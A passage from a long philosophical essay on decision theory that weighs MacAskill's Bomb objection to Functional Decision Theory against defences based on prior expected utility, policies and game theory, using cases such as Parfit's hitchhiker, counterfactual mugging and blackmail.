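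Readers of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* had a related argument about whether the situation in Bomb is real. One defended Left on the ground that, for someone with the right policy, the scene with the bomb is almost entirely a figment of the predictor's imagination. Another asked what a thought experiment could be about if not a real situation. If the predictor were perfect, the first reader would be right about Left-takers, because the scene would occur only in the predictor's forecasts. But MacAskill's predictor is wrong once in 10²⁴ times, and then a Left-taker really does see a bomb. MacAskill is asking about that Left-taker, so calling the scene imaginary doesn't answer him.

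### Judging by the odds at the start

Demski's answer, which allows for her existence, was to judge a policy by its prior expected utility, using the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill describes the case from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb, but his description also includes a predictor who is usually right. Demski thought this entitled FDT's supporters to count the other ways things could have gone. He also wanted every decision problem to come with an account of how agents get into it, because that account supplies the probabilities. In Bomb, the branch in which a Left-taker burns has a probability of 10⁻²⁴, so it gets that weight when she chooses her policy.

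Comparing the two policies requires knowing only how the predictor treats each kind of agent, which is given in the case. This defence therefore doesn't depend on FDT's unsolved problem of how to reason from counterpossibles.

Demski also put the argument in terms of game theory. A game in extensive form is a tree that branches wherever a player makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and each path through it ends in a payoff. A strategy specifies in advance what a player will do at every point where she might have to choose. It must specify the same action at any two points she can't tell apart.

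Bomb can be drawn as a decision tree with a single player. Chance first determines whether the predictor will make a mistake. The player's strategy then settles what she would do on seeing a bomb. The predictor fills the box on the basis of that choice, or of the opposite choice if he is making a mistake. Finally, she looks in the box and chooses. If she sees a bomb, her strategy must specify the same choice as before. The expected costs, calculated from the start of the tree, are the same as those in the table, so the best strategy is to take Left.

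According to Demski, CDT's answer comes from an extra requirement he calls subgame-optimality, which says that a strategy must also be the best one from every later point in the game, however unlikely the player is to reach it. Once she sees a bomb, she loses D by taking Left and $100 by taking Right, so she must take Right. UDT drops this requirement. Game theorists often want it in games with several players because it rules out empty threats, which a player would have no reason to carry out. A Left-taker's plan is not empty in that way, because she really would take Left and the predictor bases its prediction on what she would do.

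Demski credited the idea of using one-player games to an earlier LessWrong post, *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT*. Commenters there discussed a version of the counterfactual mugging that depends on a logical fact instead of a coin toss. One thought that a tree could represent this version if the agent can have prior probabilities for logical facts. Demski said that the one-player model doesn't handle logical uncertainty or multiple players. Neither limitation affects Bomb, in which the only chance event is the predictor's mistake.

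However, drawing a tree doesn't settle where it should start. Demski noticed the same problem in the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. One can start from the sight of the bomb, which leaves out the predictor and makes Right the obvious choice, or include the predictor and his possible mistakes, so that Left scores higher. Demski thought the first option left out the interesting part of the problem. MacAskill could reply that it leaves out only what no longer matters to the agent.

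MacAskill said something similar in his post. He saw no good reason to judge an agent by how well she does in possible worlds she isn't in, and he added that CDT and EDT could also do well by this test if their supporters were allowed to choose the worlds. Demski's standard limits that choice by counting only the possibilities in the account of how agents come to face the problem. Without this limit, someone could add a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a person who burns Left-takers for being Left-takers. Being a Left-taker would then cost another $1,000 in expectation (with D at $10 million), and Right would score higher. Demski's standard excludes this possibility because nothing in MacAskill's description suggests that such a person exists.

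### The gambler who lost

An agent who sees the bomb knows that she isn't in one of the good branches. Demski compared her to a gambler who has just lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, and who complains that the bet no longer looks rational. The bet was good even though he lost it. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes a similar comparison by Vaniver, another commenter on MacAskill's post, who said that criticizing FDT for what happens in Bomb is like calling the passengers on a crashed plane morons for getting on it.

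These comparisons are a fair defence of the policy. Taking Left can be a sensible policy even though the agent might burn to death, just as flying can be sensible even though planes sometimes crash. But the agent in Bomb can still avoid the loss by paying $100, whereas the gambler has already lost his money and the passengers can't get off the plane.

Vaniver also described a bet that is closer to her situation. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin toss, in which she wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. She can refuse to pay when she loses, but the predictor pays her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid him after losing. An agent who would pay makes 50 cents per bet on average, and an agent who would refuse makes nothing. But if she calls heads and the coin lands tails, she still has her dollar and can keep it.

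Her policy is plainly a good one, but it is much less obvious that she should now burn. Comparing expected losses doesn't settle whether an act is rational because it belongs to the best policy. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the 2026 post that discusses Bomb\*, suggests that the reason to burn comes from outside decision theory and is something like cooperation with one's past self. On that view, the calculation shows what her past self would have wanted, but she would need another argument to show that she owes it to that self to burn.

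### Hummus and avocado

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* includes an objection to judging choices by prior expected utility that doesn't involve predictors. MacAskill imagines choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. He used to think he preferred avocado, but after tasting both he finds that he prefers hummus. He argues that avocado has the higher expected utility by his prior beliefs, although he should obviously choose hummus. If the standard gives the wrong answer in this simple case, there is little reason to rely on it in Bomb.

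Demski replied that the standard applies to policies, and that a policy can depend on what the agent finds out. It can assign one sandwich if he finds he likes hummus and another if he finds he likes avocado, so the best policy is to eat whichever one he turns out to like.

Suppose that, before tasting, MacAskill thinks there is a 70% chance he will prefer avocado, and that the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 6.

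| Policy | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always choose avocado | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 |
| Always choose hummus | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 |
| Choose the one he turns out to prefer | 10 |
| Choose the other one | 6 |

Avocado is the better choice over hummus only if he has to choose before tasting both. If he can make his choice depend on the taste, his prior beliefs support a policy of choosing hummus if he turns out to prefer it. MacAskill's objection therefore fails against UDT, and against FDT in its policy form. The objection was somewhat excusable, because Yudkowsky and Soares's paper never mentions prior expected utility, an omission MacAskill found striking. Demski explained that the paper concentrates on problems in which uncertainty about logic makes prior expected utility unclear, and that UDT illustrates the idea better.

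Bomb differs from the sandwich case because, as another commenter observed, nobody in the sandwich case is trying to predict the agent. What he would eat if he preferred avocado doesn't affect how likely he is to prefer hummus or how much he would enjoy it. He can therefore find the best policy by separately choosing the best response to each preference he might discover, which is ordinary updating on evidence. In Bomb, what the agent would do on seeing a bomb changes the probability that she will see one, from almost 1 if she would take Right to almost 0 if she would take Left. If she picks the best response to each thing she might see, she ends up with the policy that costs $100.

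## The principle of Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he writes that an agent who has no uncertainty about the state of nature, or about the utility of each act, "should choose the action that maximises utility". The state of nature is everything apart from her act that affects the outcome, such as whether Left holds a bomb.

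### The argument

He doesn't number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. An agent who is certain what outcome each of her acts would have should choose the act with the best outcome.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that taking Left would burn her to death and that taking Right would cost her $100.
3. Losing $100 is a better outcome for her than burning to death.
4. So she should take Right.
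5. So any theory on which she should take Left is false.

The principle is attractive because expected utility is a method for dealing with ignorance. Someone who can have either a $100 bill or a $1 bill doesn't need probabilities to choose between them. When an agent has credence 1 in one state, the expected utility of each option is just its utility in that state.

CDT and EDT agents follow the principle automatically. If an agent is already certain that Left holds a bomb, learning that she is about to take Left won't make her less certain, and taking it won't make the bomb disappear. Defenders of CDT and EDT have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades, but they can agree on Guaranteed Payoffs, so it looks like a neutral test for a new theory.

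Guaranteed Payoffs is easy to confuse with dominance, the two-boxer's principle that one should choose an act if it does better in every state. Dominance applies when the agent doesn't know which state she is in, and it is much more controversial. One-boxers reject it in Newcomb's problem, but they can still accept Guaranteed Payoffs, which doesn't apply there because they don't know what is in box B.

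| Case | Verdict from dominance | Verdict from Guaranteed Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, box B opaque | Take both boxes | None |
| Newcomb's problem, both boxes transparent | Take both boxes | Take both boxes |
| Bomb with the boxes shut and no note | None | None |
| Bomb with the boxes open | None | Take Right |

Dominance compares the acts both when Left is full and when it is empty. With the boxes open in Bomb, dominance also favors Right if the agent first rules out the state in which Left is empty, because Right is better in the only remaining state. Guaranteed Payoffs amounts to applying dominance after she has ruled out every state she knows is not actual. FDT's supporters deny that she may always rule out such states. An FDT agent is certain that there is a bomb in front of her, but she still thinks that Left would have been empty if her decision function had returned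 "Left".

### How certain can she be?

Many people who think of beliefs as probabilities say that nobody should give an empirical claim a probability of 1, because no later evidence could then lower it. If they are right, Guaranteed Payoffs never applies to a real choice. MacAskill anticipated this objection and gave two replies. The first was that whether an empirical claim can have a probability of 1 depends on what counts as evidence. If "there is a bomb in Left" is part of the agent's evidence, its probability given her evidence is 1. The second was that a very similar principle could require near-certainty instead of certainty.

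He didn't write that principle out, but it might say that an agent who is almost certain of the state should choose the act that is best in that state, unless her remaining doubt is large enough to outweigh the difference in outcomes. Let δ be her probability that Left is harmless despite what she sees. Taking Left then has an expected cost of (1 − δ)D, where D is again the dollar value she puts on not burning to death. If D is $10 million, this is less than the $100 for Right only if she is more than 99.999% sure that Left is harmless.

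Oddly, a committed Left-taker might be that sure. One commenter on MacAskill's post suggested weighing what the agent sees against the predictor's record, and the numbers turn out to matter. Suppose that one time in a billion she would seem to see a bomb in an empty box, because of a hallucination or a trick of the light. If she is certain that she is a Left-taker, and that the predictor is as good as MacAskill says, she expects a real bomb only once in 10²⁴ times. When she sees one, she should think it a million billion times more likely that her eyes are wrong than that the predictor is. Left would then seem safe, and even a CDT agent with those beliefs would take it. (Doubts about the predictor would make a real bomb more likely again.)

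*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* says in a footnote that anyone who really faced such an unlikely situation should seriously wonder whether she had gone crazy, but that a hypothetical case can stipulate what the agent believes. MacAskill stipulates that she is certain.

His objection to FDT doesn't need the stipulation of certainty if the predictor is slightly less accurate. Suppose the predictor is wrong once in a million times. A policy of taking Left then costs $10 in expectation and a policy of taking Right costs about $100, so Left is still the better policy. But a committed Left-taker who sees a bomb should think it 1,000 times more likely to be real than imaginary. Taking Left would then cost her about $9.99 million in expectation, so by the approximate principle she should take Right.

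### What happens if she takes Left?

Even the claim that paying $100 is better than burning can be disputed. In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, the 2021 reply to MacAskill, a critic repeatedly asked what would physically happen if the agent saw the bomb in Left and took that box anyway, and he got several answers.

The post's author replied that she would live, without paying, because the bomb was never there. He added that she lived in all but one of a trillion trillion possible worlds. Another defender of FDT assumed for simplicity that the predictor never made mistakes. He appealed to "logical causality", by which an agent's decision determines the output of every equivalent computation, including past ones. On his account, if she takes the box in which she sees the bomb, that box has always been empty.

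The critic found this incoherent because the case stipulates that the bomb is in the box, and making the predictor infallible would change the case. He also pointed out that the two defenders seemed to disagree with each other, since one of them acknowledged that she might die.

He then granted them a perfect predictor. In his example, the agent is reaching for Right, as the predictor foresaw, when a cosmic ray hits her brain and she grabs Left instead. This is physically and logically possible, so what happens to her?

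She surely burns, and FDT's supporters can accept this because the cosmic ray moved her hand and her decision function did not return "Left". But MacAskill's predictor is fallible, so in his case her decision function can return "Left" when there is a bomb in the box, and the bomb will still go off.

Another participant, who was sympathetic to FDT, told the post's author that his answer was misleading, and that a Left-taker would hardly ever face the situation the critic was asking about. This is a better defence because it doesn't deny that the bomb would kill her. Elsewhere in the discussion, the author called it obvious that Right gives the most utility "in this specific scenario only", but he denied that this settles what she should do, saying that the real issue was which strategy to have.

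The critic asked why it wasn't about which act to take. He said it would be perfectly reasonable to take Left and accept a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of death if the boxes stayed shut until she had chosen. But he called it crazy to choose a death she could see coming and easily avoid.

Challenged to name a better strategy, he proposed that the agent follow FDT unless the predictor had mistakenly put a bomb in Left, in which case she should take Right. Another commenter replied that an agent with this strategy would almost always have to pay $100. She can't limit the exception to the predictor's mistakes, because having it means she would take Right when she sees a bomb, and the predictor will almost always predict this and put a bomb in Left.

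### Does the principle assume what is in dispute?

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* denies that every decision theory must obey Guaranteed Payoffs, and instead looks for the output of the agent's decision procedure that leads to the best outcome. Some of MacAskill's commenters thought his argument was circular. One suggested that the principle did little more than "judge FDT by CDT", and another said it assumed CDT was correct.

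The same charge came up in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated MacAskill's objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He argued that the agent should not burn herself to death for no benefit. Some FDT supporters had told him that the benefit was having a decision algorithm disposed to take Left. He answered that when she acts, she knows that no good will come of taking Left. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post objected that this assumed CDT, and that the same reasoning would support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

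An agent can satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs and still take one box in Newcomb's problem, as an EDT agent does. She does not know whether box B contains a million dollars, whereas the agent in Bomb can see what is in Left.

A better version of the complaint is that the principle excludes every policy-level theory from the start. Such theories agree with Guaranteed Payoffs as long as what an agent would do in one branch has no effect on the others. When it does, the best policy can include an act that is plainly worse in the branch where the agent performs it. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore reject UDT, even without the Bomb case. This needn't be a fault, since the premises of any valid argument entail its conclusion. But someone undecided about policy-level theories needs a reason to accept the principle.

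Everyday choices support Guaranteed Payoffs less than they seem to. Demski, replying to MacAskill's draft, said that a version of FDT would be consistent with the principle "in terms of prior uncertainty". On his weaker principle, an agent should take the act with the best outcome if the problem contained no uncertainty to begin with. Choosing $100 over $1 fits both principles equally well, because nobody has predicted the choice and no other branch depends on it. The principles differ only in cases like Bomb, where somebody has already acted on a prediction of what the agent would do. Anyone who prefers MacAskill's version has to rely on judgments about those cases, so Guaranteed Payoffs gives someone who isn't bothered by burning in Bomb little reason to change her mind.

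MacAskill doesn't rely on the principle alone, though, since he calls FDT's recommendation "implausible enough" before applying the principle to it. The principle also has some support apart from any particular case. Being a Left-taker benefits the agent in branches where Left is empty, but she can see that she isn't in one of them. Taking Left won't bring about those benefits, and it will kill her.

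FDT's supporters have a similar problem with circularity. They often argue that FDT agents get the most utility, and Bentham's Bulldog replies that each theory does best by its own measure of utility. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 response to him, summarizes the disagreement as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". Its author doesn't think the word "rational" settles which of them is correct. That seems right, but we can also compare the two standards in other cases, and in some of them Guaranteed Payoffs looks much less obvious.

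### Paying the driver

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent who has reached the city is certain that paying the driver will cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep the money. Armstrong thought this showed the principle was unsound. Another of MacAskill's commenters asked whether someone who followed it could make credible promises, and a third compared such an agent to a country that can't sign treaties because everyone expects it to break them when convenient.

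Defenders of the principle generally accept that refusing to pay is the rational act. MacAskill proposes a view he calls Global CDT, which applies CDT to dispositions and rules as well as acts. On this view, it can be right to be the sort of person who pays even though paying is the wrong act. Some people call behavior like this "rational irrationality", but he thinks the phrase is inaccurate because no single thing is both rational and irrational: the act is irrational, while the disposition that produces it is rational.

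Schwarz says much the same about the transparent Newcomb problem. He thinks taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, though he grants that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. The imagined hitchhiker in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also calls paying "obviously irrational", but she pays anyway because she committed to it earlier.

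All of this looks less bad for the principle if we take the driver out of the story. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes a sleeper only if he predicts that, thirty years after waking, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. If he is equally accurate about people who would do this and people who wouldn't, cutting off the leg is the better policy as long as waking up is worth even slightly more to her than the leg. But Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be crazy for her to do it once the thirty years have passed, because she is already awake.

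Losing the leg corresponds to losing the hitchhiker's $1,000, so a policy-level theory that implies she should pay should also imply that she should cut off the leg. Many people who would pay the driver will probably balk at this, which suggests that they were thinking partly of what she owed him. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because losing a leg is far more gruesome than losing $1,000.

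One commenter on MacAskill's post gave an example with no predictor. Suppose a woman won't lie, and the police ask whether she committed a crime. If she refuses to answer only when she is guilty, her refusal will give her away. To protect herself when she is guilty, she must also refuse when she is innocent, even though a truthful denial would then serve her better.

This is a sensible way to behave, but it isn't a clear counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs. If the police may question her again, refusing today helps her later, and a CDT agent could refuse for that reason. If they will question her only once, refusing has no such benefit. The police would then need some other way of knowing what she would have done if she were guilty, so the case would again depend on a predictor.

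### The coin bet

Vaniver's bet avoids this difficulty because he specifies that it won't affect the rest of the agent's life. Vaniver, who works at MIRI but was commenting on his own behalf, devised the bet to show that Guaranteed Payoffs prevents an agent from cooperating with herself across branches.

If the predictor makes no mistakes, an agent who would pay $1 after a wrong call collects $2 after a right one and so gains 50 cents on average, while an agent who would refuse to pay gets nothing.

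Payers do better on average as long as the predictor is wrong less than a quarter of the time. If he is wrong about either kind of agent with probability ε, a payer gains an average of 0.5 − ε dollars. A refuser gains an average of ε dollars, because he sometimes mistakes her for a payer and gives her the $2.

Suppose she calls heads and the coin lands tails. She is certain that paying will cost her $1 and refusing will cost her nothing, so by Guaranteed Payoffs she should refuse. Vaniver thinks she should pay, because she can win $2 in half the worlds only by losing $1 in the other half.

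A defender of the principle can accept the arithmetic. Being a payer is worth 50 cents before the toss, but the bettor doesn't yet know how the coin will land, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply. A CDT agent would gladly spend 40 cents at that point on a device that forced her to pay if she lost. Once she has lost, paying the dollar gains her nothing. If she keeps it, she may discover that she was a refuser all along and would never have collected the $2, but she has already missed her chance at that money. Bentham's Bulldog makes the general point that irrational people will naturally do better in a situation that directly rewards irrationality. On this view, the bet shows that it is valuable to be a payer but doesn't settle whether it is rational to pay.

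The bet is an even harder case for the principle than Bomb. Only a dollar is at stake, and payers lose half the time, so nobody can attribute the loss to a freak event or a horror of burning. Handing over the dollar doesn't seem insane, and some people will feel that the loser ought to pay.

But Vaniver's argument works only if the $2 she might have won still counts in favor of paying once she knows that she has lost. He acknowledged that the jump from considering only what is "downstream of you" to considering everything needs justification, and that the case for it hadn't been as compelling as he would like.

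## How Bomb differs from other cases in which a costly disposition pays

Someone who has just lost Vaniver's bet has gained nothing from being disposed to pay. But by the time the rescued hitchhiker has to hand over the $1,000, that disposition has already saved her life, because the driver took her to the city after seeing that she would pay.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's post called Parfit's hitchhiker similar to Bomb but less contrived. In both cases, an agent is better off being disposed to do something pointless and bad for her if a certain situation arises. But a Left-taker's disposition benefits her by getting her an empty Left box, and an agent who sees a bomb in Left hasn't received that benefit. So one way to sort these cases is to ask whether the agent already has the benefit of her disposition when she has to act on it.

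### Paying after the benefit has arrived

The one-boxer who sees a full box in the transparent Newcomb problem is in the same position as the rescued hitchhiker. The million is in front of her because the predictor expected her to leave the $1,000 behind.

The sleeper in Bentham's Bulldog's example has also already received her benefit. The predictor woke her because he expected her to cut off her leg thirty years later, and she has now lived those thirty years awake. Suppose being awake is worth $10 million to her and keeping her leg is worth $2 million. If the predictor is 99.9% accurate, an agent who would cut off the leg can expect 0.999 × $8 million, or about $7.99 million, while an agent who wouldn't can expect 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000.

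In these cases, someone who has the disposition normally has to make the sacrifice. Someone who would pay the driver has a 99% chance of having to pay him, and someone who would cut off her leg has a 99.9% chance of having to do it. Being in the city is also good evidence that the hitchhiker will pay. If she thought in the desert that she was as likely to pay as not, she should be 99% sure on arrival that she will.

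The hitchhiker who pays does what the driver predicted, but an agent in Bomb who sees the bomb and takes Left does the opposite of what her predictor predicted. Agents who take Left almost never see a bomb, and an agent who does see one should conclude that she will almost certainly take Right.

If the driver never made mistakes, every hitchhiker willing to pay would be rescued and have to pay, whereas Left-takers facing a perfect predictor would never burn. Soares's idea in the MIRI exchange is that a good decision theory makes bad situations impossible. It therefore fits Bomb better than the hitchhiker case, where someone who would refuse to pay makes her own rescue impossible.

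### Blackmail

Schwarz describes a case that is much closer to Bomb. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. FDT says you should refuse, because if you were the kind of person who refuses, he would probably not have blackmailed you. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options.

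He added that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting how people will react, so even an FDT agent might be blackmailed. He also specified that you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bomb if the blackmailer approaches only people he expects to pay. Suppose ruin is as bad for you as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer is wrong about either kind of person with probability ε. The expected cost of being a refuser is $1,000,000 × ε, and that of being a payer is $1 × (1 − ε). Refusing is the better policy only if he is wrong less than about one time in a million. If he were 99.9% accurate, being a refuser would cost $1,000 in expectation, so an FDT agent would pay the dollar. In Bentham's Bulldog's version the blackmailer wants $100, and an error rate just below 1 in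 10,000 would be low enough to make refusing the better policy.

The benefit of being a refuser is that the blackmailer leaves you alone. If he threatens a refuser by mistake, her policy has already failed to protect her, yet she faces ruin for sticking to it. Schwarz concedes that this isn't much of an objection to FDT, since he can't prove from neutral premises that she should pay, just as Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove that she shouldn't.

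Some people will have more sympathy for refusing a blackmailer than for taking Left. Refusing denies a wrongdoer his money, and a proud person might prefer ruin to giving in. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent with enough pride or spite will refuse, and that blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Such an agent does what he most wants when he refuses, whereas the agent in Bomb has nobody to spite and would much rather lose $100 than burn.

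### Counterfactual mugging

The counterfactual mugging, which Dai used to introduce UDT, comes from Vladimir Nesov's earlier LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An agent has lost a fair coin toss, and a predictor asks her for $100. Agents who would pay after losing receive $10,000 if they win. Being disposed to pay was therefore worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but she can see that she lost and won't get the $10,000.

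Nesov ruled out two easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet the predictor again. And even if physics creates many branching worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so she can't justify paying on the grounds that half of her counterparts receive the money. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents both keep the $100.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays loses far less than one who takes Left in Bomb, but she has a 50% chance of facing that loss. The loss also doesn't depend on the predictor making a mistake. He asks everyone who loses the toss to pay, so being asked is no evidence of whether she is disposed to pay.

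A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make paying the predictor seem more ordinary with an example about a raffle. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left. The company comes to your house while you are out, and your friend Bob buys one for you. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Some readers thought you would owe him the money, and one noted that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that you have a friendship with Bob to protect and might want him to do the same again. Bob also spent $100 on your behalf, whereas the predictor has spent nothing.

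Another commenter objected that there might just as easily be a predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Nesov's predictor. If the agent will meet one of the two, and the probability of meeting the one who rewards refusers is p, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is the better policy if p is above about one in three. An agent who updates on what she sees can ignore the second predictor once she meets Nesov's, but a UDT agent still has to take him into account, so she needs a view about which predictors she might have met instead. The objection doesn't make paying wrong in Nesov's case, which includes no second predictor.

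### An empty box

A variant of the transparent Newcomb problem is closer to Bomb than any of these. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing box B full. Suppose instead that he fills box B if and only if he predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B *empty*. She sees that it is empty. She gets nothing if she takes only box B, and $1,000 if she takes both.

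A UDT agent takes the empty box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent disposed to do this finds box B full 99% of the time. When it is full, she can take both boxes without affecting the prediction, so her policy is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990 on average. An agent who would take both boxes whatever she saw can expect $11,000.

Under the prediction rule in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Bomb has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem. An empty box B corresponds to a bomb in Left, and leaving with nothing instead of $1,000 corresponds to burning instead of losing $100. In both cases, being willing to accept the worse result makes the agent very unlikely to face the choice.

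The cases differ in the size of the stakes. Let G be how much better off the agent is in the good situation than in the bad one, if she does the best she can in each. Let L be the extra loss she takes in the bad situation by sticking to her disposition. If the predictor's error rate is ε for both kinds of agent, the disposition is worth having when

(1 − 2ε)G > εL

For the empty box, the possible gain G is $1,000,000 and the possible loss L is $1,000, a thousandth of the gain. For Bomb, G is only $100, and L is $9,999,900 if burning is as bad as losing $10 million, so the possible loss is about 100,000 times the possible gain. MacAskill needs a far more accurate predictor than the one in Newcomb's problem because the agent is risking death to save $100.

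The empty box also helps to show how much of the reaction to Bomb comes from the horror of burning. Taking an empty box and leaving $1,000 behind kills nobody, but it still seems pointless in a way that paying the driver doesn't. Cutting off a leg is gruesome, but the sleeper has had thirty years of life in return. The agent who takes Left suffers something worse and gets nothing in return.

In the table, the cost is what the agent gives up by acting on the disposition. The probability is the chance that someone with the disposition will have to bear that cost. The UDT verdicts assume that the predictor is accurate enough for the disposition to be worth having.

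| Case | Cost of the act | Benefit already received? | Probability of facing the cost | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker in the city | $1,000 | Yes | 0.99 | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | $1,000 | Yes | 0.99 | Take both | Take both | Take only B |
| Sleeper after thirty years | A leg | Yes | 0.999 | Keep the leg | Keep the leg | Cut it off |
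| Counterfactual mugging, toss lost | $100 | No | 0.5 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, box B empty | $1,000 | No | 0.01 | Take both | Take both | Take only B |
| Blackmail for $1 | Ruin | No | Below 1 in a million | Pay the $1 | Pay the $1 | Refuse |
| Bomb | Burning to death | No | 10⁻²⁴ | Take Right | Take Right | Take Left |

CDT and EDT agree in all these cases because the agent already knows every relevant fact that her act might otherwise be evidence for. Neither they nor UDT give any weight to whether she has already received the benefit, so that distinction matters only to someone who wants different answers in different cases.

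### Paying the driver and taking Right

Many people probably want different answers in the two cases, since they would pay the driver and take Right in Bomb. A UDT agent can't do both at MacAskill's error rate, unless she thinks burning is so bad that saving any amount of money isn't worth even a one in a trillion trillion chance of it. A CDT agent who cares only about her own life and money can't do both either, because she wouldn't pay the driver the $1,000.

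She can do both if she cares about other things. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. If such an agent minds cheating the driver more than losing $1,000, she pays him because she prefers the outcome of paying. In Bomb there is nobody to cheat, so she takes Right.

This is a consistent way to live, but it doesn't solve the problem Yudkowsky and Soares set. They say in a footnote that their dollar amounts stand for the agent's utility, so the $1,000 cost of paying already accounts for any satisfaction she gets from being honest. Someone who would pay only out of gratitude or honor should refuse in their version. She should also take both full boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, and keep her leg.

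Another possible principle gives weight to what the agent has gained. For example, she might act on a costly disposition only if, even after the cost, she will end up better off than she could have expected to be without it. A hitchhiker who pays loses $1,000, while one who wouldn't pay has an expected loss of $990,000, so she should pay. A one-boxer who sees a full box leaves with $1,000,000, while a two-boxer can expect $11,000, so the one-boxer should leave the extra $1,000 behind. In Bomb, an agent who takes Left burns to death, while one who takes Right loses at most $100, so she should take Right. By the same principle, she should pay the blackmailer's dollar and refuse the counterfactual mugger.

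The test is whether the agent comes out ahead, not whether the benefit arrived first. One LessWrong commenter imagined a symmetric version of the counterfactual mugging, in which the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. An agent who would pay either way always ends up with $9,900, and one who would always refuse gets nothing. When the predictor asks, the agent hasn't received the $10,000, and paying after heads won't cause her to receive it, because that depends on what she would have done after tails. But an agent who would pay either way comes out ahead on both results, so the principle supports paying.

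The principle does distinguish paying the driver from taking the bomb, but it has drawbacks. Under the principle, the sleeper should cut off her leg, because she would still have a life worth $8 million to her, whereas a sleeper who wouldn't cut it off could have expected only $10,000. Anyone who finds that crazy can't use the principle to explain why they would pay the driver. An agent who follows the principle also does worse on average than a UDT agent in cases like Bomb, because she nearly always pays $100.

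It is also hard to say why coming out ahead should matter. A CDT agent sees no reason to pay for a rescue that has already happened, and a UDT agent sees no need to find out how things went before deciding. Anyone who takes a position between theirs has to explain why having gained from a disposition is a reason to act on it. In the driver's case, the obvious explanation is that he helped her because he trusted her. That doesn't apply to the predictor in the leg case, who has no use for her leg.

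So accepting that one should pay the driver doesn't commit anyone to taking Left. This helps critics of FDT who would pay him, but it doesn't help defend Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, because that principle rules out paying him too.

### Predictors as players

The July 2026 response to Bentham's Bulldog quoted earlier argues that people find the verdict in Bomb strange because they treat a game as a one-person decision. It distinguishes two kinds of predictor. In the original Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do and acts on that forecast out of her sight. In Bomb, as in the transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, he forecasts how she would react to a situation that may never arise. His next action helps determine whether it does, so he is in effect a second player responding to her strategy.

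In a LessWrong comment, Nicolas Macé treats the agent in problems with perfect predictors as a Stackelberg leader, who moves first, and the predictor as the follower, who sees that move before responding. In Bomb the predictor has already acted by the time the agent chooses, but the predictor's accuracy gives the agent much the same advantage as moving first.

The July 2026 response compares Bomb to ransomware. Suppose an extortionist can encrypt data worth $10,000 to a company and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it loses the data, and he has wasted his effort and risked arrest. Once he has attacked, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a company that decides at that point will pay, and an extortionist who foresees this will attack. If he foresees that the company would refuse, he will leave it alone, so such a company loses its data only if he misjudges it.

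All this adds to Bomb is that the predictor is worse off when the agent refuses to pay, so he has a reason to leave refusers alone. The response concludes that following a good policy means burning in the rare bad branch, and that players in games often accept a loss in one branch to gain in others. It compares the disagreement over Bomb to an old one in game theory about whether to honor a commitment that no longer benefits the person who made it.

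That comparison seems right, but calling Bomb a game doesn't settle what the agent should do. On the standard analysis of the ransomware game, the company pays, because refusing would be irrational once the attack has happened. In the MIRI exchange, Soares's correspondent suspected that game theorists would get these problems right once somebody stated them precisely enough. Soares disagreed, because game theorists usually assume that the players are rational and know this about each other, which he thinks more or less amounts to assuming that they all follow CDT. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. On the standard analysis, both should betray, but two FDT agents who know that they both follow FDT cooperate.

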